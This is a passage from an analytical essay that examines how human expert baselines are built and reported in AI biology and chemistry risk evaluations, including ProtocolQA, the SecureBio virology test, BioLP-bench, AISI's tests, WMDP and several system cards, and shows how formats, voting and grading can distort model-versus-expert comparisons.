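In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI gives only the 80%. Excluding refusals, GPT-5.5 and two earlier models scored below this, and GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses more computing power for each answer, scored 81.67%. Someone reading only this card would think that models had just caught up with the experts, but GPT-4o had probably passed the median expert two years earlier. For the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, OpenAI also gives the pooled score of 54% but no longer gives the median of 42%.

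GPT-5.5 Pro's lead on the Gryphon test is also tiny. The card doesn't give the number of questions, but scores of 81.67% and 80% would match 49 and 48 right answers out of 60. If the test does have 60 questions, the model beat the experts' pooled answers by one question.

In the same card, SecureBio, which tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, reached a very different conclusion. It found that the later version exceeded all expert human scores on SecureBio's tests of biology and biosecurity knowledge. The findings don't contradict each other, because the tests were different. But SecureBio also generally compares models with the mean or median of individual experts, which is much easier to beat than OpenAI's two consensus baselines.

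OpenAI doesn't define "consensus" in the GPT-5.5 card. It doesn't explain whether the experts voted, discussed each question or did something else, and for the Gryphon test it doesn't give the number of experts either. This matters because groups can differ enormously from their members. Take five experts who are each right 57% of the time on questions with two options, and suppose their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

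10 × 0.57³ × 0.43² + 5 × 0.57⁴ × 0.43 + 0.57⁵ ≈ 0.63

So a vote improves the score by only six points, and reaching 80% this way would take about 35 experts. With four options, though, the same five people do much better, because their wrong answers are spread over three options and seldom outvote the right one. Discussion can help even more. Suppose each expert either knows an answer or guesses, and everybody defers to whoever knows. A score of 57% on four-option questions then means that each expert knows about 43% of the answers, and there is only a 6% chance that none of the five knows a given answer.

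| How five experts who each score 57% answer together | Joint score |
| --- | --- |
| Any method, if they all know and miss the same questions | 57% |
| Majority vote, two options, independent errors | 63% |
| Most popular answer, four options, independent errors spread evenly | 77% |
| Discussion, four options, everyone defers to whoever knows | 95% |

OpenAI's 80% could have come from either a vote or an imperfect discussion. On a test of tacit knowledge, discussion should help a lot, because one person in the group may have run the protocol and the others can recognise a good explanation. A vote could hurt, because four people who have never tried the protocol can outvote the one who has.

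The right baseline depends on the risk being assessed. The median score suits the risk that a model will advise a lone novice, while the consensus baseline suits the risk that it will help a well-funded team, which can already pool the knowledge of several specialists. A developer who uses the higher consensus baseline to assess the risk from novices can underestimate it, because a model that scores below a group of PhDs pooling their answers may still be a far better adviser than most beginners could otherwise get.

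OpenAI's overall judgement of GPT-5.5 didn't depend on the choice between 57% and 80%, because the company was already treating the model as "High" for biological and chemical risk, with the safeguards that go with that rating. The choice could matter a great deal for a model near the threshold.

### Baselines that change when people copy them

Most readers learn about a baseline second-hand, from the report on a new model, and details get lost. SecureBio reports 22.1% as the virologists' average on the Virology Capabilities Test, but OpenAI calls it "the median domain expert baseline" in the GPT-5.5 system card. The average and median could be the same, but one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

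The average and the median can differ widely when scores are lopsided. If five virologists scored 10%, 12%, 15%, 30% and 43%, their average would be 22% and their median 15%, so a model that scored 18% would be above the median but below the average.

The baseline has also changed. In the gpt-oss card of August 2025, OpenAI describes the test as 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio and gives an "average human baseline" of 40%. In the GPT-5.5 card, it describes the test in the same words but gives a baseline of 22.1%, so a model that scored 30% would be below the experts by the first card and above them by the second. OpenAI doesn't explain the change in either card. The published test had 322 questions, and Reed and colleagues say the o3 and Gemini reports used an early variant with a slightly different set, so OpenAI may have paired the expert score from one version with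 the questions from another.

The 21.1% in the *Beam Model Technical Report* covers only the questions without images. It is probably not a misprint for 22.1%, since there is no reason experts should score exactly the same on those questions as on the full set.

Reflection's other expert figures are harder to compare than they seem because one is an upper limit on a median and the other is an upper limit on a mean. SecureBio reports that the median expert scored below 33% on the molecular biology test, and that the mean expert score was below 14% on World-Class Biology, a test with written answers. The report then uses the 33% as a "human-expert accuracy reference" and calculates that Beam beat it by 15.5 points, so Beam's real lead over the median expert must be slightly larger.

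None of these slips changes whether models or experts scored higher on the virology test, because current models score far above the experts' 22.1%. They would matter more on a test where the scores are close, and readers could spot them only by checking the original source.

### Is a weak baseline better than none?

One reply to the critics is that even a poor baseline gives readers more information than a bare percentage, as long as the testers describe it honestly. McCaslin and colleagues take roughly this approach in their standard, which gives credit for disclosure and not for quality. Readers can then allow for the baseline's weaknesses themselves. If they know there were twelve experts, they can work out that the average is uncertain by several points, and if they know the experts had two minutes per question, they can treat the experts' score as a minimum.

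Outside pressure can also improve a disclosed baseline. Before it released the gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked METR (an organisation that tests AI models), SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review how it had tested a version deliberately trained for misuse. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. As one of the resulting changes, OpenAI specified the expert baselines.

Wei and colleagues would probably agree, since they want better baselines, not fewer. The critics have a stronger case against the claims that people base on the numbers. When the uncertainty is nine or ten points and a model is two points ahead of a group of experts, it is reasonable to say that they scored about the same, but not that the model has overtaken the experts. GPT-5.5 Pro's 81.67% against 80% and o1-preview's 81% against 79% on ProtocolQA are both results of this kind.

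A rough baseline is good enough when the gap is wide. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, while the median expert scored less than 31%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Bad luck in recruiting a dozen people is very unlikely to explain a 30-point gap. Rushed or poorly matched experts might explain part of it, but to explain all of it, those problems would have had to halve the experts' scores. A difference in the test itself, such as a harder answer format for the experts than for the model, could produce a gap that large.

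## When people and models sat different tests

OpenAI has used the troubleshooting test ProtocolQA in two formats, each with its own expert baseline. Experts scored about 79% in one format. In the other, their median score was 42% and their pooled answers scored 54%. A reader who compares a model's score with the baseline for the wrong format can therefore misjudge the gap between the model and experts by 25 points or more.

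### ProtocolQA with and without options

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology benchmarks that the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024. Each question contains a flawed laboratory protocol and a description of the failed result. For example, a protocol for separating food dyes by running a current through a gel might wrongly specify distilled water for the tank. Distilled water barely conducts electricity, so the dyes hardly move. The fix is to use a buffer, which contains salts.

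In the LAB-Bench version, the test-taker picks the fix from a list, and random guessing would score about 20%. PhD scientists with web search scored about 79%. People and models can also decline a question by answering that there isn't enough information, which earns no credit. This option makes little difference to the baseline unless experts used it often. If they declined one question in twenty, guessing instead would have added about one percentage point to their score.

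OpenAI tested o1-preview on 108 of these multiple-choice questions in September 2024. By its December report on the full o1 model, it had turned 108 ProtocolQA questions into open-ended ones, which it considered harder and more realistic. It gave the new version to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, instead of reusing the 79%. Their median score was 42% and their consensus baseline was 57%.

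The consensus baseline is 54% in OpenAI's February 2025 *deep research system card*, which covers a model that browses the web. OpenAI describes the test and the 19 scientists in the same words as before and doesn't explain the change. The difference is about three of the 108 questions, so OpenAI may have re-marked some answers.

Suppose a model scores 50% on the open-ended version. That is only four points below the 54% consensus baseline and eight points above the median scientist who took the same version. But it is 29 points below the 79% that experts scored on the original LAB-Bench test, which makes the model look far below expert level. A developer who used the LAB-Bench figure might report that the test had ruled out expert-level troubleshooting, even though the model had outscored more than half of the experts who took the open-ended version.

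The opposite mistake is to compare a model's multiple-choice score with a human open-ended baseline, which makes the model look better relative to people than it is. GPT-4o scored 57.4% on the multiple-choice version, above the 54% open-ended consensus baseline, which pooled the answers of 19 scientists. But it scored more than 20 points below the experts who took the multiple-choice version.

### How much of the gap is guessing

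Multiple choice rewards lucky guesses, so guessing is an obvious suspect. Suppose the LAB-Bench experts knew k% of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest, with a one-in-five chance each time:

k + 0.2 × (100 − k) = 79, so k ≈ 74

On this assumption, the experts would have scored 74% without the options. Guessing therefore accounts for five points of their 79%, but the consensus baseline is 25 points lower and the median is 37 points lower. If some experts declined to answer questions they didn't know, guessing accounts for even less.

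But experts rarely guess blindly. If they could rule out three of the five options whenever they didn't know the answer, half of their guesses would be right, and they would need to know only 58% of the answers to score 79%. That is close to the consensus baseline. If they knew only 42% of the answers, which is the median, they would have to guess right on 64% of the other questions to reach the same score.

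That rate is high but not absurd for this kind of question. A scientist asked why the dyes didn't move might suspect the power supply or the gel and never think about the liquid in the tank. The same scientist would probably see the problem at once if "replace the water with buffer" were listed with three changes that plainly wouldn't help. Recognising a fix is easier than coming up with one, which could explain most of the gap.

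### The options helped o1-preview even more

The results for o1-preview suggest that removing the answer options lowers some scores more than others, in which case a reader can't just subtract a fixed number of points from the old baseline. The final version of o1-preview scored 81% with options, two points above the experts. Without them, it scored below the experts' median of 42%, as did every other model in OpenAI's December comparison.

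o1-preview probably scored well below 42% on the open-ended test. OpenAI reports that two versions of its deep research model had the highest scores on that test in February 2025, at 28% and 27%. If o1-preview scored no higher than 28%, its score fell by at least 53 points without answer options, compared with 37 points for the experts.

| Test-taker | Score with options | Score without options | Success with options on questions missed without them |
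| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 79% | 42% (median) | 64% |
| o1-preview, at the highest score it could have had | 81% | just under 42% | 67% |
| o1-preview, if it only matched the best model of February 2025 | 81% | 28% | 74% |

The last column assumes that anyone who can answer a question without options can also answer it with them.

Removing the options also shrank the differences between models. The final o1-preview was almost 24 points ahead of GPT-4o on the multiple-choice version, but only eight points ahead on the open-ended one. Much of o1-preview's lead on the multiple-choice version seems to have come from skill at choosing between fixes that somebody else had proposed. This skill is more useful to a scientist who already has a few ideas about what went wrong than to a beginner who has none.

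The two versions also give very different impressions of when models caught up with experts. On the multiple-choice version, o1-preview matched experts in September 2024. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 and the models it was compared with all still scored below the 54% consensus baseline on the open-ended version. Some may have passed the median by then.

### Why ProtocolQA is not a clean experiment

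The two versions differed in more than the answer options. FutureHouse and OpenAI tested different scientists, and OpenAI's group may have been weaker, had less time or felt less motivated. The 79% score is an average and the 42% score is a median. Someone also has to grade the written answers in the open-ended version, and a strict grader could account for part of the drop.

Open-ended answers are hard to grade because a failed experiment can have several reasonable fixes. In the food dye example, a scientist who sensibly suggests checking the power supply loses the mark if the answer key mentions only the buffer. This can't happen on the multiple-choice version, because only one of the listed fixes is good.

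Grading of written answers can also be too generous to models. A model that lists ten possible problems may earn credit because the right one is among them, while a busy scientist writes down only one or two. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a successor to LAB-Bench, tells models to name a single important error because they otherwise tend to suggest several changes.

To isolate the effect of the format, testers would have to recruit one group of scientists and randomly assign which questions each scientist sees with answer options. No scientist could answer both versions of a question, because the options would give away the answer to the open-ended one. A model can take both versions because it doesn't remember the first. The results for o1-preview are therefore better evidence about the format than the experts' results, although the number of attempts complicates the o1-preview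 results.

### One attempt or thirty-two

OpenAI ran each multiple-choice ProtocolQA question 32 times and scored the model's most common answer. The experts' answers were not combined this way, so one person's occasional mistakes could lower the 79% baseline.

Voting can change a score a lot. Suppose a model picks the right option in 45% of its attempts at a question and spreads the rest evenly over the four wrong options. A single attempt will probably fail, but the right answer will nearly always come first in a vote of 32. Voting lowers the score on questions where the model picks one wrong answer more often than the right one, because single attempts would sometimes succeed but the vote will usually fail. On most tests where a model does fairly well, voting raises the overall score.

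So o1-preview's two-point lead over the experts might disappear if it had only one attempt per question. A lack of voting may also explain part of its drop in score on the open-ended version, because free-text answers are harder to tally and OpenAI doesn't mention voting for that version.

A vote among thirty-two attempts by one model also differs from a consensus of experts. The attempts share the same gaps in knowledge, so voting mainly removes careless errors.

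Some testers count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance of success on each of four independent attempts would score 76% this way. Scoring only the best of several answers also raises results. In the invented results that McCaslin and colleagues use to illustrate good reporting, a model averages 47.3% under ordinary conditions, but 63.7% with extra software support, more computing time and the best of five answers. The experts in the example average 62%, so the model is well behind them or slightly ahead depending on the test conditions.

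Whether extra attempts are fair depends on what the tester wants to know. A beginner could ask a model the same question 32 times and use the most common answer, but couldn't pick the best of five answers without already knowing a good deal about the subject. A best-of-five score therefore overstates how much the model would help a beginner.

### One correct answer or several

Results from several reports on SecureBio's virology test provide another comparison between formats. The virologists who averaged 22.1% took the multiple-response version. In the December 2024 card, OpenAI reports results on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, each with a single correct option. o1 scored 59%, 18 points more than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o must have scored about 41%.

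In SecureBio's multiple-response comparison, GPT-4o outscored 53% of the virologists, which makes it about as good as a typical virologist. Its score was therefore probably close to their 22.1%. If so, the single-answer form, on which GPT-4o scored 41%, roughly doubled its score. The gap between 41% and 22.1% therefore doesn't show that the model was nearly twice as good as the virologists.

This may also explain why the expert score OpenAI reports for the test dropped from 40% to 22.1%. Virologists who had to pick one answer could plausibly score 40%. That would put them level with GPT-4o's 41%, just as they were roughly level with it on the multiple-response form. But this is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't say that the 40% comes from a single-answer test.

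If the guess is right, changing the format lowered the virologists' and GPT-4o's scores by about the same amount, unlike on ProtocolQA. A reader would then reach the same conclusion in either format by comparing scores from the same format, but comparing scores across formats would misstate the gap between GPT-4o and the virologists by almost 20 points.

Readers of the GPT-5.5 card could make that mistake. OpenAI lists the virology test as "MCQ" (multiple-choice questions) and compares the models with the 22.1% baseline, but doesn't specify whether the models had to pick one option or all the correct ones. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose this when a test has both variants. If GPT-5.5 took the single-answer version, its lead over the virologists is smaller than it appears.

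### Tools

The human and model tests on LAB-Bench's Cloning Scenarios differed more in tools than in questions. FutureHouse's experts scored 60%, typically spending 10 to 60 minutes on each DNA puzzle, and they used software that OpenAI's models didn't have.

When the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models DNA software shortly afterwards, it found no clear effect on their cloning scores, so this mismatch may not have made the models look worse than they were. The models of 2024 may not have been able to use the software well. By 2026, Laurent and colleagues had found that tools substantially raised models' scores on their new DNA-sequence and cloning tasks, and that with tools the differences between models largely disappeared. A missing tool could therefore put a newer model at a serious disadvantage.

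Laurent and colleagues also note that models have since overtaken the human score on the original Cloning Scenarios, but they repeat LAB-Bench's caveats about that score. FutureHouse thought its experts could have done better if they had tried harder. The human score of 60% may therefore be too low, which would make it easier for a model to beat.

Web search is a more common mismatch. It seems to matter little for ProtocolQA, at least in its open-ended form, where the deep research model scored 28% with browsing and 27% without. On BioLP-bench, the other troubleshooting test, browsing made a difference of two points. But OpenAI found that browsing helped on SecureBio's virology questions, because the model came across useful information.

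Giving a model the same web access as the experts can create a new mismatch. Experts who take a test before its publication can't look up the answers, while a model that takes it a year later may be able to. OpenAI's deep research model solved 29.6% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges with browsing, but only 17.7% when OpenAI excluded the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online. OpenAI saw little sign of this on ProtocolQA or BioLP-bench, although it treats BioLP-bench as contaminated because the questions are public.

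### Different sets of questions

Models and experts can also answer different questions from the same test, even when the format is the same. When experts answer only the questions in their own field, as SecureBio's virologists did, the model looks weaker in comparison. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which experts average 62% over the whole test, but the microbiologists among them get 71% on questions in their main specialism. A model that scored 66% would beat the first baseline but not the second.

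Sometimes the model takes the shorter test. OpenAI used 33 of the 41 Cloning Scenarios questions. If the experts' 60% covers all 41, they got about 25 right. Their score on the 33 questions OpenAI used would then be between about 50%, if they got all eight missing questions right, and about 75%, if they got all eight wrong. Both extremes are unlikely, and even 50% is well above the models' scores, so the missing questions don't change who was ahead.

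They could easily have done so if the scores had been closer. Each of the 33 questions is worth about three percentage points. Four of the five models in OpenAI's comparison got 13 right and the other got 12, so the test also gave very little evidence about which model was best.

When testers shorten a test for people, how they choose the questions matters more than how many they drop. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a selection of unusually hard questions can set the standard too high. A random selection avoids this bias but adds noise. If every expert answered the same random 36 of ProtocolQA's 108 questions, the choice of questions would typically shift a score of 42% by about seven points. If each expert instead answered a different random 36, most of that error would average out across a group of 19, with no extra questions for anyone.

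Pictures cause a similar problem, because some models can't read them. A tester with a text-only model has to leave out the illustrated questions and should then use the experts' score on the remaining questions as the baseline. On the virology test, that score is only a point away from the experts' score on the full test, so the choice of baseline hardly matters. On another test, the illustrated questions could be much harder or much easier for people than the rest, and testers can't tell unless the experts' scores are split by question type.

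### Who marks the answers

The marking of written answers can favour either people or models. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised answers from their own family of models and gave them higher marks. This could also happen in the tests reported in the o1 card, where OpenAI used a version of o1-preview to grade long written answers, including o1-preview's own, after checking that the grader agreed with a trusted human expert. That check makes large errors less likely, but agreement with one person doesn't show that the grader treats human and model answers alike.

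OpenAI also had 46 biology experts compare answers by o1 with answers by other experts. They saw one of each and judged which was more accurate, easier to understand and easier to carry out in a laboratory. A version of o1 without safety training won 75% of the comparisons on accuracy and 80% on ease of execution. The baseline was demanding because the human answers came from the three best responses to each question by experts with internet access, and OpenAI reformatted them to even out differences in style.

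Yet in the same card, o1 scored below the median scientist on open-ended ProtocolQA. The two results don't contradict each other because the questions were different, but the style of marking probably also contributed to the difference. Marking against an answer key gives credit for finding one particular fault. In a comparison of two long answers, a model can win by being more complete and better organised, even if both answers contain the main point. The judges also rated ease of execution only by reading the procedures, which nobody tried out.

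Blind marking helps, and software can mark some tasks instead. In Laurent and colleagues' new cloning tasks, the test-taker designs a whole procedure, and a program simulates the result to see if it works. Such a program accepts any design that works, regardless of who wrote it or how they explain it.

### BioLP-bench, a second test of the same skill

If a fair comparison needed only a matched format, two tests of the same skill in the same format would give roughly the same verdict. BioLP-bench (Ivanov, 2024) can be used to check this because, like the open-ended ProtocolQA, it asks for short written answers about mistakes in a procedure. It has 800 questions based on 11 laboratory protocols, and its experts averaged 38.4%.

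In 2024, comparisons between BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA usually involved the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA. While o1-preview roughly matched the experts on both tests, GPT-4o reached 67% of the expert score on ProtocolQA (53 out of 79) and only 44% on BioLP-bench (17 out of 38.4). Part of this comes from guessing, which helps on one test and not on the other. Rescaling the scores so that chance is 0 and the experts are 1 removes that part:

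| Model | ProtocolQA, multiple choice | BioLP-bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, older version | 0.47 | 0.18 |

For GPT-4o, the correction removes about half of the discrepancy, and the rest is small enough to come from differences in testing. (OpenAI's own figures for GPT-4o are slightly higher, at 57% on ProtocolQA and about 20% on BioLP-bench.) Claude's two results are still far apart. Either the answer options helped Claude much more than they helped GPT-4o, or some feature of BioLP-bench, such as the required answer format, lowered Claude's score.

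Results from BioLP-bench and the open-ended version of ProtocolQA differ even more on whether models had overtaken experts at troubleshooting protocols, although the two tests have the same format. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini and all its later models had passed the expert baseline on BioLP-bench. On open-ended ProtocolQA, its best model scored 28%, while the median expert scored 42%.

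The most likely reason is that the experts had different levels of training. Ivanov tested graduate students because he couldn't afford more senior scientists, while OpenAI's 19 experts all had PhDs. If those 19 had taken BioLP-bench, they might well have scored above 38.4% and stayed ahead of the models for longer. OpenAI also considers its ProtocolQA questions more diverse and better checked. BioLP-bench's 800 questions come from only 11 protocols, so a model that knows a few of them well can gain a lot. Public questions may also have been in the models' training data. Matching the test format removes one source of error, but the choice of experts can still determine the result.

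### LABBench2 and the missing human scores

LABBench2 has more than 1,900 tasks, most of which require open answers. Laurent and colleagues designed it because models were close to the maximum score on parts of LAB-Bench, or already above the human scores. They also wanted the tasks to be more realistic. The new version of ProtocolQA has 125 questions with longer, more complicated protocols, and some require the test-taker to find the mistake in the full published document.

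Every model did worse on LABBench2 than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench. The drop ranged from 26% to 46%, apparently in percentage points, depending on the model and task type. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to the open answers and the more realistic context. But many of the questions are new, so they can't separate the effects of these changes from the difficulty of the questions.

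To test the effect of context alone more cleanly, they wrote 101 questions about scientific figures and 100 about tables, and gave each question to the models in three ways. In the easiest version, the model got an image of the figure or table. In the next, it got the whole paper and had to find the right part, and in the hardest, it had to find the paper as well. The questions and correct answers stayed the same, but the models' scores fell with each step. The scores were impressive when the models were given the figure and much weaker when they had to look for it.

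A human baseline from the image version would therefore be a poor comparison for a model's score on the version that requires a search. People would presumably lose points on the search version too, since they can also fail to find a paper, but how many is unknown. Laurent and colleagues compare models only with each other and report no new human baseline.

Without a human baseline on LABBench2, the models' drop of 26% to 46% doesn't show whether they are further from expert performance than LAB-Bench suggested. When OpenAI removed the options from ProtocolQA, the experts' typical score fell by 37 points, which is in the middle of that range. If experts lost as much on LABBench2 as the models did, the gap between them would be the same as before. Comparing a score on the new ProtocolQA with the old 79% would repeat the mistake of comparing results from different tests, and this time the test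 has changed even more.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most reliable remedy is to test people again whenever the test changes, as OpenAI did for ProtocolQA. At the rates in McCaslin and colleagues' sample report ($200 an hour and seven and a half minutes per question), one expert would need 13.5 hours for 108 questions and earn $2,700, so 19 experts would cost about $51,000. All of LABBench2 would take one person 239 hours and cost nearly $48,000, or more than $900,000 for 19 people. This is probably an underestimate, since a single cloning question can take an hour. If each expert answered a different random tenth of the tasks, the total would be closer to $90,000.

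Finding experts is an obstacle, as well as paying them. Experts who have already seen the questions with answer options can't retake them without the options, so each new version needs new people, and a narrow field may have few left.

It is far cheaper to change the model's test to match the people's. If the only human score comes from a multiple-choice test with web search and one attempt per question, the developer can also run the model under those conditions and report both results. The comparison is then fair, but it is limited to the older, easier format. A model that matches experts at picking the right fix from a list may still be much worse than they are at finding a fix without the list.

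Developers can disclose how tests differed with almost no effort. McCaslin and colleagues want them to report any important differences between the model's test and the people's, as well as any changes they made to another organisation's test, such as OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA. They think such changes can make a test more valuable, but outsiders can't understand them without good documentation.

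A reader who knows about a mismatch can usually work out which side it favours, but seldom by how much. Anyone could have predicted that experts would score below 79% without the answer options, but few would have guessed the 42% that OpenAI found when it tested its 19 scientists.

School examiners use statistics to convert scores between two versions of a test. They have some people take both versions, or put some of the same questions in both, and use the results to work out which scores correspond. AI testers could use the same method to convert an old human baseline with a small group of experts, instead of collecting a full new one.

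The method assumes that changing the test version affects all test-takers with the same score in roughly the same way, which is doubtful when some of them are models. If experts lose 37 points on ProtocolQA without the answer options, a simple conversion would turn o1-preview's 81% into 44%, slightly above the median expert. Its actual score was below 42%, and probably below 30%. A conversion based on the virology test might have worked much better, since GPT-4o and the virologists seem to have lost about the same amount there. To find out in advance whether a conversion would work for a given test, testers would need to give both versions to a sample of experts and to several models.

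## How far chemistry has comparable baselines

Almost all the expert baselines discussed so far come from biology. Chemistry has fewer, and the one for a test of weapons-related knowledge is among the weakest. A claim that a model outperforms chemists therefore usually rests on weaker evidence than a claim that it outperforms virologists.

ChemBench, which Adrian Mirza and colleagues published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025, is one attempt to compare models with chemists on chemical knowledge and reasoning. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for an older, unrelated set of eight chemistry tasks, so comparing a model's ChemBench score with a chemist's requires checking that both come from the same test.

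### A matching pair of tests

The fairest way to compare the two fields is with tests that the same people built in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has such a pair, one in chemistry and one in biology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, presents results on both. Each test has more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. AISI keeps the questions private, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

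For the baselines, AISI recruited people with PhDs in relevant topics or what it considered equivalent experience. They averaged 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. In its chapter on the two fields, AISI doesn't report how many people took part, how long they had or what they could look up, and it refers readers elsewhere for its methods.

By 2025 the best models scored 60% above the experts in biology. This figure must be relative to the experts' score of 38%, not in percentage points, because AISI also puts the models of 2022 at 40% below the same baseline, and a score 40 points below 38% would be negative. The best biology score was therefore about 61% (38 × 1.6), up from about 23% in 2022.

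AISI doesn't state the chemistry lead as a number in its text. In a blog post about the report, AISI claims in a heading that models far surpass PhD-level expertise in biology and chemistry, but in the text below it makes that claim only for biology, "with chemistry fast catching up". That could mean catching up with the chemists or with the lead in biology. The second reading fits better with the report's list of milestones, where models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in both fields.

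Chemistry may appear to lag partly because its human baseline is higher. A model that scored 61% on both sets would beat the biologists' score by 60% in relative terms, but the chemists' by only 27%. A perfect score would be 163% above the biologists' and 108% above the chemists'. A smaller lead in chemistry therefore doesn't show that models know less chemistry than biology.

The biology baseline may also be a little low. AISI's example of equivalent experience is four or more years in biosecurity policy, and someone with that background could know much less about laboratory technique than a working biologist. If such people made up a fifth of the biology group and averaged 20%, the others would have averaged 42.5%, and the models' lead over them would be 44% instead of 60%. AISI doesn't give the real proportion, so this only illustrates how much the choice of people could matter.

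The expert chemists scored higher than the expert biologists on their respective tests as a whole (48% against 38%), but lower on the questions about troubleshooting experiments (38% against 44%). A model that scored 50% on every part of the chemistry test would therefore be only two points ahead of the chemists overall, but 12 points ahead on troubleshooting, which is probably the part closest to helping someone in the lab.

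AISI reports that every frontier model it now tests beats the experts at troubleshooting, and that the best models score almost 90% higher than the experts. It gives this figure alongside the 44% baseline, so the figure seems to describe biology and would mean a score of about 84%. Language models grade these answers, and AISI says checking the quality of such graders is still a significant part of its work.

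AISI also had models write full laboratory protocols for biology procedures, scored the protocols for feasibility, and tested some of them in a laboratory to see whether the scores were right. Its report describes no equivalent laboratory check for chemistry.

### The human score on WMDP's chemistry questions

AISI's chemistry questions cover ordinary science as well as skills that could be misused. The best-known public test of hazard-related chemistry is part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues had specialists write questions on topics near or leading up to dangerous knowledge, and removed any the specialists flagged as sensitive. The original set had 412 chemistry questions and 1,520 biology questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives 408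 for chemistry and about 1,270 for biology.

The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from the AI company xAI, gives human baselines of 61% for the biology part and 43% for the chemistry part. The table lists these beside the scores of three models. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Zephyr-7B, a small model that anyone can download, on the original questions.

| Test-taker | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry |
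| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| People, as reported by xAI | 61% | 43% |
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81.6% | 59.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 90% |

The human baseline in chemistry is low, at 43%. If people guessed at random among four options whenever they didn't know an answer, they knew only about 24% of the answers (24 + 0.25 × 76 = 43). The same calculation for biology gives 48%. Zephyr-7B, a general-purpose model, scored about the same as the people in chemistry and slightly better in biology.

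The questions may be obscure, or the people tested may have been chemists from other specialties or not chemists at all. xAI attributes its human baselines to "previous work" and doesn't say who took the chemistry test, how many people took it or what resources they could use. It warns that the baselines probably underestimate experts with experience in a question's domain.

Changes to the question set can't explain the low chemistry score. Removing four of the 412 questions could not change a score of 43% by as much as one percentage point. The version matters much more in biology, which has lost about 250 questions, so it helps to know which version the people took.

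The low human baseline in chemistry inflates model scores on the scale where guessing is 0 and the human score is 1. Grok 4.20 gets 1.8 in biology and 3.6 in chemistry, although its raw scores in the two fields are a point apart. Nearly all of the difference comes from the lower human score in chemistry, so it does not mean that the model is far more superhuman there. If specialists in the right areas knew 80% of the chemistry answers and guessed the rest, they would score 85%, and Grok 4.20 would be five points ahead of them instead of 47.

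There is also less evidence that WMDP's chemistry questions are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge. While writing the biology questions, Li and colleagues set aside 122 that were too sensitive to publish. They gave these to two models, which scored about as well on them as on the public biology questions. This suggests that the public biology questions are a reasonable stand-in for the private ones. They report no such check for chemistry.

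The test can still help rule out a danger. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The weak human baseline hardly matters for this purpose with current models, because a score of 90% isn't clearly low compared with any plausible group of experts. The baseline does matter when somebody uses its 43% to claim that a model is more than twice as able as a chemist.

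### How system cards cover chemistry

xAI's assessment of chemical risk relies heavily on WMDP, its only chemistry test. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI reports five biology tests, all with human baselines: WMDP's biology part, the Virology Capabilities Test, ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios and FigQA, which asks about figures from biology papers. Together, these cover knowledge, troubleshooting, DNA puzzles and reading scientific papers, while WMDP's chemistry part covers only knowledge.

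xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has a similar imbalance. By a count that leaves out tests of whether the model refuses requests, it has six biology tests and, again, one in chemistry. This time xAI gives no human scores in the section on biology and chemistry. It judges the model against its own safety thresholds, and concludes that Grok 4.6 falls below them on dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses.

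The lack of a human score is more of a problem in chemistry than in biology. A reader comparing Grok 4.6 with virologists can look up SecureBio's 22.1%, find out how SecureBio obtained it and check whether the formats match. For the model's 85.3% on WMDP chemistry, the nearest available figure is the flawed 43% in the earlier card.

Comparing the model with its predecessors doesn't help much either. Grok 4.20 scored 90% on WMDP chemistry, Grok 4.5 scored 87.3% and Grok 4.6 scored 85.3%, so the newest model did worst. The drop from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 amounts to about eight of the 408 questions. At scores this high, small changes in the testing conditions or in which questions a model declines to answer probably outweigh any real difference between the models, so the decline is unlikely to mean that they have become worse at chemistry.

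xAI explains its emphasis on biology in the Grok 4.20 card. It considers biological weapons likely to have the greatest potential scale of harm, and thinks that frontier models may significantly lower the barrier to making them. This is a sensible reason to spend more on biology. An infectious agent can spread from person to person, whereas a chemical harms only those who are exposed to it. But it doesn't justify a chemistry assessment with no troubleshooting test and no well-described expert score, since a smaller risk still needs a measurement good enough to show whether it is growing.

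The imbalance between biology and chemistry is smaller in xAI's safeguards. After the Grok 4.20 results, xAI added filters for restricted knowledge in both fields, and for Grok 4.6 it tests refusals of dangerous requests in each field separately. Good results on these tests show that the safeguards recognise such requests, but not how much chemistry the model knows or how it compares with a chemist.

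These counts come from one developer, and other companies may divide their effort differently, but the available tests are also weighted toward biology. Besides the virology test, developers can use SecureBio's expert scores for its molecular biology test and for World-Class Biology, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* does. A developer who wanted equally well-documented baselines for hazard-related chemistry would probably have to commission them.

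### New chemistry benchmarks with human scores

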